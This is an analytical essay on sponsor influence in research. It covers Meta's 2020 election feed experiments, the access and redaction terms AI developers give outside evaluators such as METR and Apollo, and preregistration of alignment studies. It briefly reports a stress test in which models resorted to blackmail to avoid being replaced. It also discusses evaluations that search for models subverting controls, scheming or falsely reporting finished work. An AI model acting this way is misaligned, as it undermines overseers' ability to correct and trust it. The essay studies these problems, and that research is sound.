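Adult users in the United States saw an invitation at the top of their feeds in August 2020. Those who agreed shared data on their activity and received five surveys. From 24 September to 23 December, a randomly chosen group saw their feeds in reverse chronological order while a control group kept the usual ranking. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), by Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, reports a sister experiment with 23,377 participants that used similar recruitment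 and ran on the same dates.

According to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023), the researchers had predicted that a chronological feed would reduce polarisation. They measured polarisation both as disagreement on issues and as *affective polarisation*, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. They also expected people with this feed to know less about the campaign and take less part in politics.

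The new feed changed what people saw on Facebook. The chronological figures in the table's first three rows come from applying the reported percentage changes to the ranked feed's averages.

| Share of the average Facebook feed | Ranked | Chronological |
|---|---|---|
| Political content | 13.5% | about 15.6% |
| Content from untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | about 4.4% |
| Uncivil content | 3.2% | about 1.8% |
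| Content from politically like-minded sources | 53.7% | 48.1% |
| Content from sources on the other side | 20.7% | 18.7% |

People also used Facebook less. The control group spent 73% more time on it each day than the average monthly user, and the chronological group spent only 37% more. Dividing 1.37 by 1.73 gives 0.79, so the chronological feed cut the time spent by about a fifth. (The figures also show that the volunteers were unusually heavy users.)

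But after three months, Guess and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in either kind of polarisation, in political knowledge or in other key attitudes. The sister experiment, which reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third, also found no detectable effect on its eight main attitude measures. It could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations, so it was large enough to detect a moderate change.

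These results are weaker evidence about how the algorithm had already affected people. The participants had used ranked feeds before the experiment, their friends still used them, and Wagner thinks an election is probably the time when polarisation is least likely to fall. Turning an algorithm off may also not reverse the effect of turning it on. Pixel Envy's *The Political Effects of Twitter's Feed Algorithm* quotes the abstract of a paper on a seven-week experiment on X in 2023. People who switched from a chronological to an algorithmic feed moved towards more conservative opinions, while those who switched the other way showed no comparable change. X is a different platform, and neither switch changed affective polarisation, but the result shows how an experiment that only removes the algorithm could miss its influence.

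### "Independence by permission"

Wagner published his assessment in the journal Science alongside the first papers in July 2023. He called the studies rigorous, transparent and trustworthy, but said the project should not be a model for future work with industry, because the academics had "independence by permission". He explained his reasons in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, an interview with Hendrix (2023).

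Meta limited the questions the academics could study. Some wanted to invent new features that might reduce polarisation or help people recognise true claims, and test them on the platform, but Meta would not allow this. The experiments instead changed or removed existing parts of the platform. The agreement let Meta reject designs only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, but Meta knew its own systems far better than the academics did, which gave it a lot of room to decide what was practical.

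Access to data was another problem. Academics who work with social media companies sometimes become temporary employees to use the raw data. This team refused because it wanted no financial ties to Meta, so it had to rely on Meta's staff to handle the data. Former employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. Once, the academics asked for data on who was connected to whom and understood that they couldn't have it. After Science had accepted their paper, a Meta researcher said that network data would have been possible. Wagner could not tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

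Meta's staff also recommended finishing the papers on the platform experiments first, and told Wagner that these experiments were probably the least likely to find large effects. The experiments were quicker to analyse than the other studies, and the academics agreed to the order. Whatever the staff's motive, the first headlines were mostly good for Meta.

In the academics' public account, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, they proposed and selected the research questions, and Meta could not restrict or censor their findings. Wagner accepts that they controlled the analysis and the framing of the papers, and that they could not have done this research without Meta. The two accounts mostly agree on the facts but differ on whether freedom within limits set by the company is enough. Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023)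 reports that some participants praised the access but warned against using the same model again.

The agreement left Meta free to describe the results as it liked. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, wrote that they added to research showing "little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful 'affective' polarization" (Clegg's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023)). Few serious critics think social media *alone* causes polarisation, and Wagner and Science both objected to Clegg's interpretation. Stroud and Tucker had already stopped Meta from releasing the statement before the papers came out. They said that nobody knew why attitudes had not changed, and that three months might have been too short.

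### The emergency changes to the feed

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out a bigger problem in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. The control group's feed had therefore changed during the experiment, and the original paper had not reported this.

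Bagchi and colleagues used a separate dataset from Meta, which counts how often users saw links to news sites. They found that untrustworthy news fell by about 24% as a share of all news views between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) describes a similar finding by Bandy and Diakopoulos, who used people's browsing data and found that Facebook's changes reduced visits to low-quality sources.

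This matters most for the finding that the ranked feed contained 41% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. A rough calculation suggests that the emergency changes could explain part of that gap. For every 100 untrustworthy posts in a chronological feed, a ranked feed of the same length had about 59. The period that Bagchi and colleagues identified covers 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If the changes cut untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24% on those days and did not affect the chronological feed, then without them the ranked feed would have had about 68 such posts, a gap of 32%. If the cut had applied on all 91 days, the ranked feed would have had about 78 without it, a gap of 22%.

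So Facebook's ordinary algorithm may still have shown less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, but the advantage was probably smaller than the paper suggests. The calculation can't settle this, because the 24% covers Facebook users in general and uses a different definition of untrustworthy sources. If election misinformation was surging at the time, the emergency changes may also have had a larger effect than the 24% shows.

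The experiment correctly compared the chronological feed with the ranked feed Facebook was using at the time, because users were randomly assigned and both groups lived through the same election. But the dispute undermines any claim about Facebook's algorithm in normal times, including claims based on the findings about attitudes. People who switched to the chronological feed gave up a ranked feed with unusually little untrustworthy content. The extra untrustworthy content they saw could have cancelled out some benefit of the switch, although nobody has shown that it did.

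Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that the original authors stood by their overall conclusions but agreed that their results apply only to the algorithm Facebook was using at the time. They noted that they had already warned in their paper that a different ranking system might give different results. Meta told Holden Thorp, the editor of Science, that it had been forthcoming about the emergency measures. Wagner told Thorp that Facebook had announced the changes publicly, but that the researchers had not discussed them much.

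There is no evidence that Facebook changed the feed to influence the study, and it had an obvious reason to fight false claims of fraud after an election. Bak-Coleman and colleagues go too far when they call the measures secret and compare them to fitting air filters to a factory only while someone measures its pollution. But the public still does not know the timing and effect of most of the 63 changes. A company that did want to look good could change its product during a study for that purpose, and its partners might never find out.

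### Publishing freely about a system the company controls

Preregistration and free publication let readers see that the researchers had predicted the chronological feed would reduce polarisation, and that it did not. The preregistered plan also made any outcome switching easier to detect. In one of the project's studies, the researchers disclosed about three dozen departures from their plan. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see each departure as a chance to hide an unwelcome result, but readers can at least examine the disclosed ones.

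They can also disagree with the authors' statistical choices. In a study of people who left Facebook or Instagram before the election, support for Donald Trump fell slightly, with a p-value of 0.015. It rose to 0.076 after a correction for the number of measures tested, so the authors did not count the result as significant. Because the paper gives both numbers, Bak-Coleman and colleagues could point out that the result would have passed the looser test Meta had used for benefits.

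Meta did not block unflattering results either. One of the first four papers found that conservatives and liberals saw very different political news on Facebook, and that almost all the widely shared political stories that fact-checkers had rated false reached more conservatives than liberals. But the promise of free publication had no deadline. Facebook had hoped the first papers would appear in mid-2021, but they came out two years later. A later paper, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026), appeared more than five years after the election. The work was complicated and peer review takes time, so Meta may not be to blame for the delays. Still, a company can change its product several times before a paper about the old version is published.

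Relying on the company's data had caused problems before the election project. In Social Science One's work with Facebook, researchers waited almost two years for a dataset. They had published several papers before anyone discovered that it was missing nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that this was deliberate. Preregistration would not have revealed the error, because the researchers could follow their plan perfectly and still analyse incomplete data.

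Some experiments can avoid this dependence. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) built a tool that reorders people's feeds on X without the company's cooperation, and used it in a preregistered ten-day experiment during the 2024 election campaign. Moving posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes altered affective polarisation. The experiment had 1,256 participants, far fewer than Meta's. X still supplied the posts that the tool reordered, so a change to its algorithm could have affected the results.

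When researchers do need the company's help, the record of the study has to include the changes the company makes. Bagchi and colleagues want platforms to disclose major changes to their algorithms consistently. For an experiment, the company could agree to give the researchers a dated log of every change that might affect either group, and they could publish it with the results. Outsiders would also need some way to check the log. In this case, they could check for changes only because Meta had released a second dataset, which by September 2024 it had not updated for two years. AI evaluators face a similar problem if a developer updates a model during testing. But the developer can keep a fixed copy of the model, while Meta could not freeze a feed that depended on what millions of people posted each day.

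## Sponsor influence in AI research and the terms given to outside evaluators

Nobody appears to have measured a funding effect in alignment research, as the Cochrane review and Oostrom's comparison of psychiatric drug trials did in medicine. The available evidence comes from AI research more broadly and from what outside evaluators disclose about their dealings with developers.

### Evidence from other AI research

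Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies with tobacco companies in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020). They argue that both industries used research funding to improve their image, sway universities, steer scientists' questions and find academics who already agreed with them. They also looked up the funding of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies.

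Abdalla and Abdalla concede that the analogy is imperfect, and they do not accuse the professors of dishonesty. Their count shows that funding from technology companies is common, but they did not compare the work of professors who took it with the work of those who didn't, so they could not tell whether it had an effect. The case against the tobacco companies rests on millions of internal documents, and the public has seen far fewer from technology companies.

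There is better evidence on which questions companies choose to study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss et al., 2025) compared 1,178 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, which developers do before releasing a model, and gave less attention to problems in released products, such as bias. The study also found large gaps in research on medical and financial uses, misinformation and addictive features.

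This resembles the food companies' preference for studying exercise, but there is an innocent explanation. AI companies can work on a model before release, which outsiders usually can't, so it makes sense for the companies to specialise in pre-release work. But they also hold most of the data on how people use their products, so if they don't study the resulting harms, it is hard for anyone else to.

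FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that the nonprofit Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians and announced in November 2024. In December, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. The arrangement became widely known in January 2025, and some of the mathematicians learned that they had been writing problems for OpenAI. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had verbally agreed not to train on them. Epoch said that its contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that it should have negotiated harder.

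When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%. OpenAI may have used a different version of the model, more computing power and a different selection of problems, so the lower score does not show that OpenAI trained on the answers. But when OpenAI announced its own score in December 2024, readers could not have known that the company had also paid for the test and seen most of it.

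The second case involves Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that a few companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

Selecting the best score exaggerates quality even if every vote is honest. If 27 versions are equally good and chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points above the true value. Publishing only that score is publication bias within a single company. The website's operators disputed the size of the effect, and new votes after a release will gradually correct a lucky score. Several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta, so they had a conflict of interest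 too.

### When a result counts as favourable

A high score on a mathematics test clearly benefits the model's developer, but a safety finding is harder to classify as favorable or unfavorable. If evaluators conclude that a model behaves well, the developer can release it with more confidence. An alarming finding can also help the developer, because customers and investors can take it as evidence that the product is powerful. It may also build support for rules that smaller rivals would struggle to follow.

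A recent example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. It is hard to say which conclusion would have suited Anthropic best. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public when the assessment appeared, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, and investors might welcome faster progress. Less than two months earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged the industry to slow down. The finding supports his warning that AI is advancing too quickly, but it is also embarrassing for a company that wants a slowdown.

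This ambiguity could reverse the result of a study like the Cochrane review. Suppose 60 of 100 sponsored assessments are alarming, compared with 40 of 100 independent ones. If we count reassuring findings as favourable to the sponsor, the risk ratio is 40/60, or 0.67, and sponsored evaluators look tougher than independent ones. If we count alarming findings as favourable instead, the ratio is 60/40, or 1.5, and the same evaluators look biased towards the sponsor.

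Some findings would clearly be unwelcome to any developer, such as evidence that its public claims are wrong or that a rival's models are safer. Oostrom found the largest sponsorship effect where drug companies competed directly, so comparisons between AI developers would be a good place to look for a similar effect. But evaluators have reasons to avoid such comparisons. In the notes to its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR says it tried not to invite comparisons between the four participating companies on capabilities or safety.

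A study would also need a comparison group. Researchers without ties to a developer can test its released models, so the study could check whether they reach different conclusions from evaluators who work with the company. Unreleased models would be hard to study this way because almost nobody without ties to the developer can test them.

### Access in place of money

METR, an outside evaluator, is financially independent of AI developers but still depends on them in other ways. It raised commitments of about $71 million in roughly six months, according to its August 2026 funding update. Its supporters include foundations, individual donors and the UK government's AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from the European AI Office. METR refuses money from AI companies and from frontier developers' employees, so no developer could close it by cancelling a grant.

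A developer could still end METR's access to unreleased models and internal data. The free tokens METR accepts are a smaller form of support, because METR could use its donations to buy tokens for a public model but could not buy Anthropic's training records.

Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models for signs of deception, takes the opposite view on payment. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that it generally charges a fair market price for its work. It won't accept payment that depends on the outcome, or other grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. A fixed price gives a company no direct way to reward a good result. But the company can still choose a different evaluator next time, much as drug companies could take their trials to commercial research firms when universities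 asked for better contracts.

Evaluators can have other interests in a developer's goodwill. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its outside assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. A refusal is some evidence of independence, but a possible sale of that size would give an evaluator a much larger financial interest than any assessment fee.

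Evaluators can also have personal ties to the companies they evaluate. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. This is a fair standard to aim for, but it would be hard to meet in a small field where the people who understand frontier models have often worked or trained together.

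The Frontier Risk Report shows how dependence on access can affect an assessment. METR wanted to keep good relationships with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which influenced the project's design and its decisions about redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant". A careful editor might cut such claims anyway, so these omissions would bias a report only if flattering claims faced a lower standard. Outsiders cannot check whether they did.

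METR also let companies leave the project without public notice at any point before they approved the release of non-public information. Four companies stayed to the end, but if a fifth had left after seeing an early draft, the public might not have found out, just as it might not find out about an unpublished trial. METR says the process was still an improvement on earlier agreements, some of which required it to get companies' approval for its reports.

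### The terms agreed in late 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. The sources were anonymous, and companies often ask for more in negotiations than they expect to get.

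Two days later, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include expertise and independence, which rules out anyone who holds shares in the company.

Amodei had compared this arrangement to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. That is a real legal difference, since a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. But ending such a public arrangement would hurt Anthropic's reputation, and METR could tell people that Anthropic had ended it.

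OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire in November. The table compares two of these agreements with METR's work for the Frontier Risk Report and its autumn assessment of Anthropic.

| Assessment | What the company may remove | What the evaluator may say about removals | Other important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, four developers (spring) | Any non-public information about itself | METR may note them, and did so when it judged them highly relevant | Companies could leave silently |
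| METR at Anthropic (autumn) | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether findings depended on it | Anthropic could decline requests for data |
| Apollo at OpenAI (four months) | Confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How removals affect its conclusions | Staff statements need confirmation |
| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions | No published results on internal-only models |

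None of these companies has the kind of veto that Boots had over Betty Dong's paper. The evaluators can also describe the restrictions they work under. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right essential to its agreement with OpenAI. The right is an improvement, because many of the medical researchers in the Danish and Swiss studies had accepted restrictions that their published papers never mentioned.

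Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that it cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally confirms it in an "attestation". Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team skipped a planned safety test. Apollo can publish this if it finds a record of the missed test or if OpenAI confirms the engineer's account. If OpenAI refuses and Apollo has no independent evidence, Apollo can only report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

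OpenAI has a legitimate interest in checking employees' statements before they are published, because one employee may be mistaken or may know only part of the story. But the more a statement would embarrass the company, the less reason it has to confirm it. In his work on Meta's election study, Michael Wagner reported that a Meta researcher had said, too late, that the academics could have had data on users' networks. Under Apollo's terms, he would have needed Meta's confirmation or separate evidence to publish that.

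The limit on Transluce's work may matter more, because its staff will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but cannot publish results about such models. Readers can test released models themselves, at least in part, so the restriction withholds the findings they are least able to get elsewhere. Transluce will give an unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can take disagreements directly to it. This gives a body above OpenAI's executives a chance to act on an unpublished finding, though the committee belongs to the organisation that controls the company.

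OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who take part. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are all reasonable grounds. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and it will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. That record could be very useful, because a refusal to provide data, unlike a redaction, would not otherwise be visible in the final report.

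Some of the evaluators think the terms are inadequate. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had treated the project as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo accepted the work anyway. It is encouraging that evaluators can publicly criticise a developer while working inside it, which a medical researcher under Dong's contract could not have done.

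### Why developers want confidentiality

AI developers have better reasons for secrecy than Boots or Apotex had. A detailed account of how Anthropic trains its models might help a rival train better ones, whereas Dong's finding that four thyroid drugs were equivalent would not have taught a rival to make a better drug. Patents allow a drug company to publish what it has invented and still stop others from selling it, but AI developers protect many of their training methods by keeping them secret. A 90-day delay in publication, which gives a university time to file a patent, would do little to protect those methods.

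Secrecy can also improve safety by keeping information from other AI developers, as well as from malicious actors. If a report explained how one company had sped up its research, other developers could copy the methods, which would make it harder to slow AI development down.

Reuters' sources said the companies also worried that evaluators might take secrets to competitors. This worry is understandable, since METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Stolen data is another risk. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and that attackers probed its systems in May and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. The attempt failed, and METR believes the attackers saw no sensitive information, but it described both incidents as near misses.

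The precautions have drawbacks. According to Reuters, one idea under discussion was to have company employees watch the evaluators as they worked. Company staff may speak less freely to evaluators when a colleague is watching. Another idea was to bar evaluators from working at two companies at the same time. That would make leaks less likely, but it would also leave an evaluator more dependent on one developer and less able to compare it with others.

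The same fact is often both a trade secret and evidence about risk. For example, the amount of computing a company uses to train a model is commercially sensitive, but it also helps to explain how quickly the company's models are improving. A rule that allows redactions only for confidential information therefore gives less protection than it seems to, because a company can have a good reason to remove a fact that it also wants to hide.

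### What Anthropic redacted in November

METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic is the clearest test so far of how such redactions affect a report. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI.

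METR could share its main conclusions freely, but it writes that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to say where important redactions had occurred, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

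The published evidence is weaker than the main conclusion. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic's models had improved on this index almost twice as fast since October 2025 as before (1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and an analysis that included other developers' models gave 1.4. From these numbers alone, a reader could believe that the pace of progress had doubled or barely changed. Most of the METR team settled on about two, partly because of unpublished evidence, and said that 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

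Anthropic does not appear to have dictated METR's findings. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

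The numerical difference is small, but it shows what access can achieve, because nobody outside the company could have noticed it without seeing the private report. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also assessed the August report's argument about risk. It agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low. But it also thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold, an unwelcome finding for a developer.

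The result also seems to have surprised METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Ryan Greenblatt, a METR researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This makes it less likely that METR simply found what it expected. Anthropic could still have influenced the result, because it could decline individual requests for data and so had some control over what METR saw.

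METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report, published in May 2026, was easier for outsiders to judge. In February, Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. The evidence included a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model, which METR criticised for its small sample, framing and lack of detailed questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. The argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it.

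METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of what it had learned since the model's release, including from its own tests. It published both its original review and an updated one that took account of Anthropic's planned corrections, so readers could see what had changed. However, the report relied heavily on non-public evidence, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

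In both cases METR criticised Anthropic's evidence or wording but agreed with the company that the risk was low. An evaluator that wants to keep its access might do this, but we would also expect it if Anthropic was right about the risk and careless in arguing for it. Outsiders could judge the May dispute for themselves, because anyone can understand why a missing answer should not count as a "no", but in November they had to trust METR on the points that mattered most.

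Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

This matters more when experts disagree about methods. When an accountant approves a company's books, readers don't need to see every receipt, because accountants have standard ways of checking them. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, argues that research on losing control of AI has no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems would try to undermine human control. Much of the evidence that METR saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and METR's own team did not fully agree on the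 answer.

An honest evaluator can also make mistakes. The Health Effects Institute and several expert research groups missed a statistical error for years, even though they could publish their methods. Other researchers would need to see the redacted evidence to look for a similar error in METR's assessment, and only Anthropic can decide whether to share it.

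## Preregistration and study registers in alignment research

METR was able to mark where Anthropic had redacted evidence from its autumn assessment, but readers of AI research rarely get any sign of the analyses that researchers tried and left out. AI experiments allow a great many such analyses. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether language models show *anchoring*, the human tendency to let an arbitrary number pull an estimate towards it. The versions differed in the model, the wording, the questions and the handling of extreme answers. Some showed strong anchoring, some none and some the reverse, so a researcher could have reported almost any conclusion without making up data.

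Preregistration limits this freedom in drug trials, where most of the evidence suggests that it helps. How much it would help in alignment research depends on the kind of study.

### Testing a claim and searching for surprises

Preregistration suits *confirmatory* alignment research, which tests a specific claim, such as that a new training method makes a model less deceptive. In *exploratory* research, researchers put a model in strange situations to see what it will do. A fixed plan suits this work badly because researchers cannot choose a main measure for a behaviour they have not yet imagined.

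In one well-known example, Anthropic researchers found that models in a fictional scenario would sometimes resort to blackmail rather than accept being replaced. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a dispute over the rigour of such tests. It quotes Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers, as saying that the team had always stressed that the finding came from stress-testing and did not represent normal use. As a stress test, the study is good evidence that the behaviour can happen but poor evidence of how often it does. To measure how often, researchers could register a plan and run a second study. They would need new scenarios, because the old ones drew their attention precisely by producing the behaviour.

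Many safety claims need both confirmatory and exploratory work. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators working inside a company should try to verify or falsify its safety claims. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make, including that its model never tried to subvert the company's controls while staff were using it internally. That claim is definite, but checking it requires searching for such attempts, and an evaluator who doesn't search hard will probably find none and confirm the claim.

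The evaluator can still register how it will search. Suppose it reads 3,000 records chosen at random from a million records of the model's internal work, and finds no attempt at subversion. Even if it would recognise every attempt it saw, the upper 95% confidence limit for the rate is about 3 / 3,000, or 0.1%, so as many as 1,000 of the million records could contain an attempt. If the evaluator has to choose the sample size in advance, it will learn before it starts that reading 3,000 records cannot show that the model never attempts subversion.

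### A worked preregistration

Suppose a developer has a training method that is meant to make its model more honest about its own work, and a nonprofit agrees to test the method. The nonprofit has three measures: how often the model falsely says it has finished a task, how often it hides a mistake, and how often it invents a source. It also has four sets of prompts and two other AI models that can grade the answers, which makes 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 possible analyses.

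If the method does nothing and the analyses are independent, the chance that at least one shows a statistically significant difference is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. Half of these false positives would make the method look harmful, so the chance of at least one in its favour is 1 − 0.975²⁴, or about 46%. The real figures would be lower, because two graders who read the same answers will usually agree. But a nonprofit that wanted to please the developer would still have a fair chance of finding a favourable result to report.

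A preregistration for this study might contain the following:

| Item | What the nonprofit registers | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Main measure | Share of scenarios in which the model falsely says it finished a task, across all four prompt sets | Reporting the best of 24 analyses |
| Model versions | Two fixed copies that differ only in the training method | Replacing a copy that does badly |
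| Number of scenarios | 1,000 for each copy | Stopping when the result looks good |
| Effort spent eliciting lies | 40 hours of writing prompts that tempt the model to lie, all before the comparison; same prompts for both copies | Looking harder for lies in one copy |
| Grading | One named grading model with fixed instructions; people check 200 random answers | Switching to a kinder grader |
| Exclusions | Technical failures only; a refusal to answer counts as no lie | Dropping awkward answers |
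| Result for the claim | Lies fall by at least 5 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval excludes zero | Celebrating a trivial improvement |
| Result against the claim | The whole confidence interval lies below a 5-point fall | Calling a failure "inconclusive" |

The study can count against the developer's claim only if it uses enough scenarios. Suppose the model lies in 20% of scenarios without the method and in 19% with it. With 1,000 scenarios for each copy of the model, the 95% confidence interval for the fall in the lying rate runs from about −2.5 to 4.5 percentage points, so the result counts against the claim. With 200 each, the interval would run from about −6.8 to 8.8 points, and the developer could truthfully say that the result was compatible with a large improvement.

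The choice of grader can matter just as much. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) studied how the software around a model affects its safety scores, and used another AI model to judge the answers. A simpler grader that looked for words typical of refusals would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings.

Vaccaro would add to the plan how many prompts the researchers had already tried, which models they had tested, and whether early results had shaped the hypothesis. The nonprofit can still run all 24 separate analyses if it labels them as exploratory.

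A plan could also include forecasts. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Alan Chan suggests that people test their understanding of AI systems by predicting evaluation results before running the evaluations. If the developer also recorded which result it would prefer, later researchers could measure a funding effect without guessing which safety findings count as favourable.

### What a careful plan leaves open

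Preregistration doesn't ensure that a test measures what it is meant to measure. Gringras registered a set of questions to measure sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and then realised that they didn't measure a safety property. Gringras added a better set in a public addendum, where readers can see and judge the change, and kept the original questions as a control.

A preregistered plan also doesn't affect what the developer offers for testing. A company could try five training methods in private, test each one itself, and invite the nonprofit to examine only the one that worked. The nonprofit would then publish an accurate result about a method that was selected because it had already done well. The nonprofit could reduce this problem by asking the developer to state in the preregistration what similar tests it has already run.

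### A register of evaluations

A register would record that an evaluation exists even if the evaluator cannot plan it in detail, so it suits exploratory work better than preregistration does. When the developer grants access, the evaluator would record both organisations' names, the date, the subject and the expected date of a report. The evaluator would later add a link to the report or say who ended the work and why. A register would have shown whether any company withdrew from METR's spring assessment without announcing it.

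Apollo Research's announcement of its work at OpenAI already does part of what a study register would do. On 16 November 2026, Apollo said that six of its staff would spend four months studying whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone could detect it in the model's reasoning. If no report appears in 2027, people will know to ask why. But evaluators and developers choose whether to announce their projects, so nobody can count the ones they don't announce.

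Since May 2026, contributors to Inspect Evals, a shared collection of AI tests, have registered new tests by submitting a small file that points to the code, according to its *About the Register*. The register helps people find tests, but it doesn't show who has run them on which models, or what the results were.

A register of outside evaluations would also miss the tests that developers run themselves. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues looked at recent reports that large developers published about their models and found very little information about why the companies had chosen particular benchmarks, or whether they had tested the models on other benchmarks and left out the results. Developers could enter their own safety tests in the same register, but they run so many that they would probably have to enter only the ones they use to justify a release.

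### Sealed entries for confidential models

Some entries would reveal too much if published immediately. A rival might learn that an unreleased model exists, or a criminal might learn which dangerous ability a company is worried about. The register could disclose only that such an entry exists and publish the rest when the model comes out, or after a year if it never does.

The evaluator can prove that it has not rewritten a sealed plan. A computer program turns the plan into a *hash*, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single word. The nonprofit publishes the hash on the first day and the plan later, and anyone can then run the program on the plan to check that it produces the same hash.

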